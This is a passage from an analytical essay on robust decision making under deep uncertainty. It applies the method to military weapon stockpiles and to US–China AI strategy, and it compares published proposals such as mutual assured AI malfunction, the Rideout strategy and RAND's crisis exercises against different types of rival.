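Analysts call the middle column coverage and the last column density. A smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage, and analysts also want a box with few enough conditions for officials to remember. Here they might choose the third row and report that the strategy fails when the rival can race unnoticed for more than two fifths of the contest and racing alone brings a gain of more than 16. If failures occur in several clusters, the analysts remove the cases in the first box and run PRIM again. Cases with a passive rival and a small shared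 cost would form another cluster for this strategy, because holding back then wastes a chance to get ahead.

Analysts can use the description of a failure to decide what to change. If better monitoring halved the detection lag in every case, the share of failures would fall from 40 per cent to about 15. The government would have to weigh that improvement against the cost of the monitoring. It might also add a signpost, such as evidence that a small lead in AI grows quickly. The analysts then test the revised strategy on the same cases. Robalino and Lempert's procedure ended by searching the wider set of combinations for counterexamples to the recommended policy, which could prompt another round.

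Davis recommends planning specific changes in advance and deciding which signals should trigger them. He also expects some surprises that no one has listed, so he wants organisations to keep general capabilities and enough agility to respond.

Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, but does not determine the best strategy. Decision-makers still have to choose, for instance, how much performance in the most likely future to give up for protection in the others.

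### Choosing a stock of bombs and missiles

A military has to buy guided weapons years before it knows which war it will fight, and it cannot easily swap one type for another once a war starts. In *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997) used this problem to compare the traditional method with exploratory modelling.

The analysis began with a single best-estimate scenario, a war in Southwest Asia in 2001. Its enemy targets came from a Defense Intelligence Agency threat assessment, and it assumed good weather and no aircraft losses. An optimising model then chose the weapons that would finish the campaign soonest. The modelled campaign took 22 days and used 15,502 of the first weapon, 6,960 of the second and 5,003 of the third.

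The recommended mix changed erratically when Brooks and colleagues made small changes to the weapons' reliability, the rate at which aircraft flew missions or the deployment schedule. Planners who get such results usually suspect the model or the data, and may order an expensive review of both. Brooks and colleagues ran the same model over a much wider range of conditions and concluded that the trouble came from the analysts' reliance on one main run and a few small variations, rather than from a fault in either.

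When very different choices produce almost the same result, a small change in an optimising model's inputs can completely change its recommendation. Suppose a force armed entirely with one missile finishes a campaign in 22.0 days, and a force armed entirely with another finishes in 22.1. The model selects the first. If a slightly lower estimate of that missile's reliability lengthens its campaign to 22.2 days, the model switches the entire purchase to the second, although the choice hardly affects the war. A planner who sees only the recommendation will think the decision is very sensitive to reliability. Seeing both campaign lengths would show the planner that either missile will do, so the planner could choose the cheaper one.

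The wider set of runs gave Brooks and colleagues the full range of weapon mixes that would achieve the campaign's objectives. A planner could then add a limit on cost or risk and see which mixes remained, or look for a mix that would also work in other wars. The study's purpose was to demonstrate the method, so it did not recommend what to buy. This kind of analysis often needs tens or hundreds of thousands of computer runs, which was a serious obstacle in the 1990s.

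Loeb (2005), in a dissertation on precision-guided weapons, found that the Pentagon still based purchases on demand forecasts from a few specific scenarios and did not properly account for cost. Planners therefore could not easily see how much more effectiveness extra money would buy across a range of wars.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the full RDM procedure to the American stock of air-launched weapons. They generated many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns, whereas the earlier study had simulated a single campaign. A fast model assigned weapons to targets in each campaign, and the weapons left at the end affected the supply for the next. They tested alternative strategies against these futures and found one that was robust over a wide range of them.

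The plan's success depended on the rules for replacing used weapons as well as on the desired mix of types. A single campaign cannot show the effect of the replacement rules. Suppose one country keeps 1,000 missiles and can build 100 a year, while another keeps 800 and can build 250 a year. Each fights a war that uses 700 missiles, then another of the same size three years later. The first country has a larger reserve in the first war but only 600 missiles for the second, which is too few. The second country has rebuilt its stock to 800 by then and has enough. A planner who examined only the first war would probably prefer the larger stock.

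Lempert and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and discussed how the Pentagon might fit RDM into its existing planning process. The study shows that analysts can apply the method to a realistic defence problem. It is weaker evidence that RDM would lead the Pentagon to buy better weapons, because showing that would require a comparison with purchases made in the usual way.

Both weapons studies treated the adversary's intentions as part of the scenario. In the 1997 study, the enemy had already gone to war and its targets were on a fixed list. The 2016 study varied the campaigns, which allowed for uncertainty about which wars the United States would fight and, in part, about what its adversaries want. But unlike a rival type, a list of campaigns describes what adversaries do rather than how they respond.

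Using a fixed series of campaigns matters less in a munitions plan than it would in a study of AI strategy, because the number of missiles needed to destroy a column of tanks is much the same whatever the enemy's motives. Even so, it leaves out the possibility that a larger stock might deter one adversary from attacking and alarm another into building up its own forces. In a study of racing and restraint, a similar omission could determine the result. If the cases specified only whether the rival races, they would leave out the security seeker, and the analysts could run millions of cases without finding the mistake. To avoid it, they would have to treat the rival's type as an unknown and use the model to calculate the rival's response to each strategy.

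### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Analysts use RDM when they have no reliable probabilities. But to say that a strategy succeeds in most futures, they have to decide how much each future counts. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this weighting may introduce probabilities implicitly.

In the PRIM example, the conditional strategy fails in 40 per cent of the cases when the racing gain ranges from 0 to 40. If the analysts limit the range to between 0 and 20, the share of failures falls to about 15 per cent. Halving the detection lag gives the same improvement, but here the analysts have only dropped some of the cases in which a mistake would do serious harm, without changing the strategy or the world.

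Counting every case equally works like the old rule of treating all cases as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad point to a 1972 paper by Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues, an early source for the idea of robustness in planning. Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the plan with the largest share of acceptable outcomes is the same as assuming all outcomes are equally likely and valuing each at 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

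Analysts can try to avoid this by testing each strategy against a range of probabilities rather than a range of futures. If they cannot say whether the chance of a dominance seeker is 20, 50 or 80 per cent, they can calculate the strategy's expected value at each figure and see how often it does well enough. But they then have to decide how much weight to give each probability. Savage had already objected to probabilities of probabilities because they reduce to ordinary probabilities. An official who gives equal odds to 20, 50 and 80 per cent has in effect put the chance at 50 per cent.

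Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defense of RDM against Savage's objection, which assumes that one of the listed probabilities is correct and that the official does not know which. Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, no single probability is correct and the whole range is the right response. On that view, the weight attached to each figure in the range is not the probability that the figure is true, so it cannot be used to calculate an average.

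They are not sure how many people this will persuade. RDM's own developers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails for the usual kind of RDM study, which tests strategies against futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer for such studies.

Scenario discovery suffers less from this problem than a count of successes does. The conditional strategy's regret exceeds 10 whenever L × R does, however the analysts spread their cases, so they can report that condition and leave officials to judge how likely it is. PRIM's choice of box and the percentages attached to it do depend partly on the spread of cases. An official should therefore pay more attention to the conditions in an RDM report than to a statement that a plan works in 85 per cent of futures.

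Dropping the count altogether can hide differences between policies, however. Suppose two climate policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if they fail completely, but one does much better in between. A rule that considers only the best and worst cases treats them as equal. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness appeals largely because it takes those middle cases into account, and it is hard to say that one policy does better in more of them without some way of counting.

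### The case for settling for good enough

Wanting a strategy to be robust does not by itself explain why it should only have to be good enough. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, which considers every possible set of probabilities and selects the option that is best under the largest share of them. It emphasizes robustness as much as RDM does, but it counts only the cases where an option is best. RDM's developers cite Starr's rule as an inspiration, so Mogensen and Thorstad ask why the developers replaced "best" with "satisfactory".

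Herbert Simon's reason for satisficing does not quite apply to RDM. He had in mind a person who saves effort by looking at options one by one and stopping at the first acceptable one. RDM may save effort by using a sample of futures, and it encourages people to look for new strategies, but its final step compares all the candidates side by side, so ignoring the best one at that point saves no effort.

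Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better reason in the theory of voting. They treat the probabilities that a government cannot rule out as members of a committee. Under Starr's rule, each member votes only for its favourite option, while under robust satisficing, each member votes for every option it finds acceptable (approval voting).

Voting for a single favourite can split the support for similar options. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins. With approval voting, most of these supporters would vote for both versions, and one of them would still win.

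The AI payoffs can produce the same result. If the only possible rivals are a dominance seeker and a security seeker, the conditional strategy has the highest expected value when the chance of a dominance seeker is between about 12 and 85 per cent. That range covers 73 per cent of the possible probabilities, so Starr's rule selects the conditional strategy. But if an analyst lists five versions of it that differ only in minor details of monitoring, and each is the best option in a fifth of that range, then each version is best for less than 15 per cent of the probabilities. The rule then selects racing, which is best for just over 15 per cent.

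An analyst can divide almost any policy into many versions, so a rule that rewards or punishes such divisions is a poor guide. Approval voting avoids this problem only if the standard for an acceptable result stays fixed as options are added or removed. RDM studies usually measure success by regret, which depends on the best option available. If the standard is a regret of 10 or less, the conditional strategy passes against a dominance seeker in the original table, where its regret is 5. Adding sabotage to the options raises the conditional strategy's regret to 20, so it fails. If the standard is instead a payoff of at least 25, it passes in both cases.

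Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold rather than the usual RDM practice of using regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret, arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to protection against changes in the list of options. They also think a fixed threshold matches what people mean by a catastrophe. Global warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but every policy would then have zero regret.

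This is a good reason to report catastrophes separately from regret, but a fixed threshold is little help when no option can meet it. For example, with a shared cost of 300 and a threshold of zero, racing, restraint and the conditional strategy all fail against a dominance seeker, so the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them in that state.

A small change in a fixed threshold can also switch the recommendation. In the example with two possible rivals and a shared cost of 30, racing has an expected value of 30 whatever the probability of a dominance seeker. If the threshold is 30, racing is acceptable at every probability and is recommended. If the threshold is 31, racing is never acceptable, and the conditional strategy is recommended because it is acceptable up to a probability of about 82 per cent. The people using RDM choose the threshold.

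Several options may also pass in every case. The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that a person may choose any satisfactory option, even over a better one that requires no further sacrifice. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a more moderate version, in which an option must be robustly satisfactory and other considerations then decide among those that pass. For example, the government should still reject any option that another one dominates.

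Approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite, but many other voting methods exist, and some need no threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the biggest remaining obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

### A procedure for institutions

Some of this criticism matters less if RDM is a practical procedure and makes no claim about what makes a decision right. Thorstad defends that reading in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*. A heuristic leaves out some information to reach a good decision with reasonable effort. For example, keeping the default settings on a phone can be sensible even though being the default isn't what makes a setting right.

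Thorstad thinks RDM is a heuristic designed for institutions. It reduces a vast number of possible futures to a sample and then to a few conditions, so it leaves out a great deal. It also gives unusual attention to how people build the model, search for options and revise both, which theories of choice tend to take as given. His example is London's flood defence, where planners had to decide how high to build a wall along the Thames that would last until 2100, although climate models are unreliable for a single city that far ahead. They could test different heights against many combinations of water level and urban growth, then use the results to design new options.

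Institutions can do more analysis than individuals, make decisions in groups, and usually have to explain those decisions. RDM suits them because people who disagree about the likely future can examine the same set of cases, and officials can point to the conditions under which their plan would fail. Thorstad contrasts RDM with simpler company rules, such as Cisco's policy of buying only firms with no more than 75 employees, at least three quarters of them engineers. Such a rule works for one kind of decision in one kind of company, while agencies have used RDM for flood defences, energy policy and water supply.

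This reading makes it more important to know how well RDM works, because a heuristic is worth using only if it tends to lead to good decisions in the circumstances where people use it. Nobody can establish that by reasoning alone, and Lempert and his colleagues accepted in 2006 that empirical tests are needed to show whether RDM improves decisions.

The evidence so far is limited. In a 2017 experiment by Min Gong and colleagues, participants used a computer tool to recommend a policy for managing a fishery. Some saw the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others as a forecast. Those who saw scenarios more often chose policies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This suggests that presenting uncertainty as scenarios can lead people towards robust choices, but not that those choices turn out better.

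Mogensen and Thorstad note that such studies examine how people use and view the tools today. The policies may take decades to produce results. Mogensen and Thorstad also observe that the many failures of traditional forecasting do not show that RDM is better than the other alternatives.

In RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) reviewed methods for a newly established Air Force planning organisation. They concluded that methods for deep uncertainty suited it best, and highlighted robust decision making (RDM). RAND developed RDM, so its recommendation is weaker evidence than an independent comparison of the method's results would be.

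Weapons purchases could provide such a comparison sooner than climate policy, because stocks run low and wars break out within a few years. Even then, one war would be weak evidence of the plan's quality. A robust plan gives up some performance in the most likely future to avoid failure in others, so it will often look wasteful if that future arrives. Evaluators would have to compare many plans over many outcomes, much as Friedman scored officials on thousands of judgements. An agency that buys weapons every year could eventually build such a record, but a government may decide only once whether to race for AGI.

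## Published AI strategies set against many possible futures

Several strategists have tried to test AI policies against a range of futures to see which hold up, using argument where robust decision making uses computers. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on emerging global risks, warns against planning around a single danger, because a crash programme to build AGI might spur China to race and a moratorium might let China pull ahead.

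The proposals below vary the speed of AI progress more often than they vary what the rival wants.

### Eight worlds from three questions

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government before studying law. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, start from three questions:

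- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time and stay uneven across tasks?
- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, for instance by theft or by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, or will catching up be slow and costly?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to imitate American advances later?

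Two answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a crash programme, tighten export controls, explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and pace development so that safety keeps up |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
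| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Either hold back or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily and spread AI through industry and the military |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety, medicine and education |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones take hold |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

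In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might need a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with wartime-style powers over industry and export controls as strict as it can enforce. They also consider an agreement with China to limit development while both sides build safety systems, though they expect it to be fragile. In World Two, the United States needs no crash programme and could slow its own frontier work without much fear of losing its place. In World Seven, rivals can copy anything quickly, so instead of the secrecy suited to World One, Washington might do better to publish safe versions of its systems and pay for data centres abroad. Export controls could even get in the way.

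Computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, allies and risk management are priorities in most of the worlds. For everything else, officials should pick the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They should then guard against the worst results in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely, and prefer policies that are reversible or work in several worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change on each question and revise the odds.

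The procedure resembles Ellsberg's compromise, but Sullivan and Feldman do not say how much weight to give the dangerous worlds. Two officials who agree on which world is most likely could therefore still choose different strategies.

The question about China is whether it is racing, not what type of rival it is. The China that races in World One could therefore be a dominance seeker or a security seeker, and an agreement to hold back would last only with a security seeker. Sullivan and Feldman do recognise that China responds to events, since they expect that a China that was not racing would start overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. Replacing the yes-or-no question with the three rival types would produce a grid of twelve worlds.

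The questions about progress and copying fit easily into the payoff model. Superintelligence raises both the value of arriving first and the shared cost of a race. Easy copying raises the value of coming second, which shrinks the racing gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that arriving first is worth 100 with superintelligence and 40 without it, and that the shared cost is 30 or 3. Coming second is worth a fifth as much as arriving first if catching up is hard and four fifths as much if it is easy. With everything else as in the first regret table, and all three rival types possible, the largest regrets are:

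| Progress and catching up | Racing gain | Shared cost | Race | Hold back | Conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 5 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| No superintelligence, hard to copy | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| No superintelligence, easy to copy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under minimax regret, racing is the best choice only where there is no superintelligence and AI is hard to copy, because the race is then almost harmless and a lead still lasts. Sullivan and Feldman reserve their emergency measures for superintelligence that is hard to copy, where racing has a regret of 30. The two answers are compatible because that regret comes from provoking a security seeker, while their World One assumes that China is already racing. If China would race whatever the United States did, a crash programme would have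 no regret.

Across all four rows, the conditional strategy has the smallest maximum regret, at 7. Sullivan himself also hedged in office. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration set out to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid a conflict.

### Six archetypes and the price of a no-regret step

Where Sullivan and Feldman vary the world, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, vary the aim. They compare six archetypal strategies, each built around one national goal. A summary that ChatGPT wrote, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists them with their main risks:

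| Archetype | Goal | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible technology leadership | Stay ahead in frontier models, computing power and chips | Freely available models erode the lead |
| Domestic adoption | Upgrade every sector of the economy with AI | Disrupted workers and hesitant agencies slow it down |
| Global network predominance | Make American chips, cloud services and data centres indispensable | Other countries resist, or buy subsidised Chinese systems |
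| Domestic safety and alignment | Reduce catastrophic risks and license models | Innovation slows while other countries ignore American rules |
| Shared benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and daily life | Inequality and distrust |
| Shared benefits for the world | Apply AI to development, health and climate | Tight budgets, and competition from China for partners |

The summary also lists nine difficulties that any strategy faces, including that AI progress might stall or explode and that geopolitics is shifting. The list omits uncertainty about what China wants, although the archetypes would fare very differently against rivals with different aims. Technology leadership is the natural choice against a dominance seeker, but a security seeker could easily mistake it for a race. Domestic safety is better suited to a security seeker, since slower innovation matters most when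 the rival will not slow down too.

Mazarr and Agachi conclude by proposing several "no-regret steps" as the foundations of a strategy. In the strict sense, a step has no regret only if taking it turns out at least as well as skipping it in every state of the world, whatever the rival's type.

Few steps pass that test easily. Mazarr has recommended five domestic measures, listed in a RAND newsletter, that look like good candidates:

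- build AI competence in the public sector
- teach AI skills throughout society
- use AI and targeted laws to improve the information people get
- combine AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy
- support AI applications that widen opportunity

Each measure requires money and skilled people. Engineers who train civil servants have less time to build frontier models or secure data centres, and that loss would hurt most against a dominance seeker. A security seeker has little to fear from better tax administration, though it might worry if the defence ministry gained the same skills. Against a passive rival, the measures are justified only if their domestic benefits outweigh the money and staff they use.

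They may well do so, since most of their benefits do not depend on the rival. But for the same reason, they do little to help a government choose between racing and restraint.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, make the more cautious claim that their recommendations are low-regret. To qualify, a policy must target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It must be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research on a large scale. It must not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could misuse.

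These tests guard mainly against being wrong about the technology and about regulation. According to Fist and colleagues, one area that passes them is extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. That is probably a low-regret step against a dominance seeker, but against a security seeker it could start the race that the extra time was supposed to make safer. In the first regret table, a 10 per cent chance of starting such a race loses 3 points, more than the 2 points that the conditional strategy loses by checking. Verification technology and diplomacy, which also pass the tests, would make the conditional strategy work better.

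Oversight of a country's own AI companies is harder to assess because its value depends partly on the rival's aims. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a model in which each state first decides how closely to supervise its AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot monitor its own industry can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Licences, audits and registers of computing power provide that proof, so they may make restraint possible against a security seeker. Against a dominance seeker, they still make AI safer at home but do not produce restraint, and openness could expose secrets. RAND therefore recommends verification methods that conceal sensitive information.

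### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put survival ahead of victory. They recommend making the American AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. These measures are meant to avoid a disaster such as a war with China and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

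The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In the 1950s American and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that would disarm them, so each side had reason to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s enough weapons could survive a first strike that neither side had to hurry. On a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger said that the system had become more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings, and that time is an asset.

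He and Mueller compare the AI contest to shooting the rapids. A government has only limited control over the speed of the technology and can't see far ahead, so much of its task is to keep the boat upright. They consider different courses and paces of AI progress, and they give the same advice for every course. They also worry about how China and the United States misread each other, but they do not distinguish between a China that wants dominance and one that wants security.

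How well the nuclear analogy works depends partly on whether a rival seeks dominance or security. The nuclear standoff became calmer when both sides had weapons that could survive an attack. If only the United States protects its data centres, a dominance seeker has less to gain from attacking them, but a security seeker may feel worse off because it has lost its last means of stopping an American project it fears. Data centres also differ from missiles in that a surviving missile can still destroy a city, however many missiles the other side has built, while a surviving data centre doesn't stop a rival from moving further ahead.

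A government that adopts Rideout still has to choose how fast to develop AI, and resilience measures meant to make the transition calmer can strengthen the case for racing. Suppose the danger of war between great powers accounts for 20 of the 30 points of shared loss, and resilience removes it. The shared loss and racing's largest regret both fall to 10, while the conditional strategy's largest regret rises to 12. The government is better off than before, but minimax regret now favors racing.

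Resilience may also take fewer resources away from AI development than it seems. A RAND paper on resilience describes it as a source of competitive advantage and emphasises how people deploy AI over how companies develop it. Much of the work would fall to firms, infrastructure operators and local governments, which mostly do not compete with AI laboratories for researchers.

### Deterrence by sabotage and Mazarr's alternative

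Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to deter rivals from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that countries would use cyberattacks on a rival's data centres or even physical strikes on the computing and energy supplies that AI training needs. Hendrycks and his colleagues combine the threat with limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay competitive.

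The argument for sabotage covers two futures, one in which a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, and one in which the rival keeps control and gains overwhelming power. Other states' survival is in danger in both, so sabotage looks justified either way. The rival's capabilities would therefore trigger an attack almost regardless of its intentions.

The proposal is also partly a prediction. *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, starts from the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence.

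Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat would work. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly could also block an attack meant to stop it. They fear that anxious monitoring by both sides would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

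Mazarr's own proposal has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, offer some transparency, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather much better intelligence on AI progress and accidents. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make society harder to damage by dispersing and hardening AI facilities, improving cybersecurity and preparing for disasters. He points out that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

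"Restraint" in this proposal means not attacking the rival or using AI to subjugate it. It does not require slower AI development, and a security seeker could take continued American investment as a reason to race, so the promises might prevent a war over AI without preventing the race.

For Mazarr, the most important uncertainty is how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. He expects it to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would give one side complete mastery. He concedes that a sharp threshold could change leaders' calculations, and he relies on resilience to absorb the shock if a crisis comes. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that a promise not to attack is weakest when a government thinks it is about to lose everything. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game called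 Breakwater, which RAND researchers have begun playing to explore when competitors would attack.

Invented numbers can show how much depends on these factual disagreements. In the earlier sabotage example, an attack yielded 45 against a dominance seeker and 0 against a security seeker. A threat that works makes both sides hold back, which is worth 60. If the threat stops a dominance seeker half the time and the government attacks successfully the other half, deterrence yields 52.5, compared with 25 for the conditional strategy. If the government also has a 10 per cent chance of attacking a security seeker by mistake, deterrence yields about 52 against that rival, compared with about 55 for a conditional strategy with the same chance of racing by mistake. Deterrence then has a much smaller maximum regret.

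If Mazarr is right that the rival would ignore the threat and the attack would fail, and the resulting war leaves the government with a payoff of −30, deterrence has a regret of 60 against a dominance seeker, higher than any regret in the first table. Both cases use the same rule, but Hendrycks and Mazarr disagree about whether sabotage would work, how reliably governments can recognise a bid for dominance, and how quickly AI will change the balance of power.

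### The case for a plain race

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (2025) sets "global AI dominance" as its aim and tells readers that the race is America's to win. It proposes to get there mainly by freeing private companies from regulation. Officials who plan for the worst have a reason to agree, since maximin picks racing in the first regret table. (RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, despite its title, asks policymakers to compare the merits of competing strategies because nobody can know AI's course.)

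A stronger argument for racing is that it may be the best way to make restraint possible later. Fist and colleagues want a longer lead partly because it gives time to deal with risks. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down by itself in World Two, where China is not racing and would find it hard to catch up. A government that gives up its lead to hedge may find stopping too risky when it matters most.

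Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of its rival and will need 10 months of safety work before it can take the most dangerous step. If hedges such as inspections, dispersed facilities and slower development use up 4 months of the lead, only 8 remain, and the rival overtakes it before the work is finished. Without the hedges, it could stop for 10 months and still be 2 months ahead.

This is a serious objection to the conditional strategy, because the regret tables count checking as a loss of only 2 points. If hedging meant losing a dominant position, that figure would be far too low. In RAND's model of restraint, verification also becomes less effective as AGI appears closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. A government that holds back now and hopes to negotiate later may find that its rival no longer has much reason to comply.

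But the example assumes that the rival does not speed up in response. This assumption holds for a passive rival and for a dominance seeker, which is already racing. If racing provokes a security seeker into gaining 6 months, the American lead falls to 6 months, less than the 8 that hedging would have left. Neither lead is long enough for the United States to finish its safety work alone. A joint pause would give it enough time without requiring a lead, but racing makes a pause harder to negotiate. Verification also becomes less effective over time, which is a reason to build it early, and a plain race neglects this work.

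The plan to race first and slow down later also requires a leader that will stop when ahead. By then its government will have spent years telling companies and voters that every month counts, so it would need a limit set in advance and probably a way to enforce that limit on its own companies.

### The proposals against the three rival types

In the table, "addressed" means that the proposal discusses a rival that behaves roughly like this, even if it uses other terms. "Inferred" means that the entry extends the proposal's advice to a rival it does not discuss separately. Most of the inferred entries are in the columns for security seekers and passive rivals, so the proposals give the least guidance on the rivals against which racing could be a mistake.

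| Proposal | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | Push at the frontier and tighten controls, most of all in World One (addressed, as a China that is racing) | Try for mutual restraint (inferred from World One) | Protect the lead and let safety keep up (addressed, as a China that is not racing) |
| Mazarr and Agachi | Take the no-regret steps and give priority to technology leadership (inferred) | Take the no-regret steps and give priority to domestic safety (inferred) | Take the no-regret steps and give priority to adoption and shared benefits (inferred) |
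| Frelinger and Mueller | Harden the AI industry and counter the rival's new weapons (addressed) | Use resilience to gain time and reduce misunderstandings (addressed, as mutual fear) | Take the same measures, with less urgency (inferred) |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Threaten sabotage, and carry it out if necessary (addressed) | Keep the threat but avoid a mistaken attack (inferred) | Stay competitive and leave the threat unused (inferred) |
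| Mazarr | Keep pace, harden targets and be able to retaliate (addressed) | Promise not to attack and offer transparency (addressed) | Keep investing and build resilience (inferred) |
| Trump administration | Race (addressed, as a contest already under way) | Race (inferred) | Race (inferred) |

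## Exercises and simulations of AI crises

RAND and several other groups stage AI crises as games, in which people play officials and have an hour or two to decide what to do about a rival's AI programme, or about an attack that nobody can explain. They do this because officials in a real crisis would have little time and no choice of rival, whereas someone proposing an AI strategy has months to think and can choose which rival to write about.

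### How a "Day After" exercise works

In a "Day After" exercise, a group playing senior officials advises a national leader during an invented crisis. RAND used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version about a conflict with Iran. RAND ran this version six times in five months, revising it along the way.

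The AGI version runs on a platform called Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. They loosely represent the interests of their assigned departments, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks like today's.

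The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions and then discuss their aims and the courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared. In the second, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again and review their earlier advice. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from several sessions and identify the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they thought someone should have written beforehand.

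RAND invited current and former US officials, its own analysts and outside researchers to the four Robot Insurgency sessions in 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts, but the mix varied a lot between sessions. One had 11 officials and no analysts, and another had one official and 11 analysts.

Rich Girven writes that RAND ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in about a year, and that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has now run hundreds of simulations.

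### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the choice between racing and restraint. RAND ran it six times with groups that included experienced policymakers, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the results. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

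Players had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. They also argued about what was holding American companies back and often recommended capital investment, looser energy regulation, and access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed most about how much it would matter if China built AGI first. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding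 with China.

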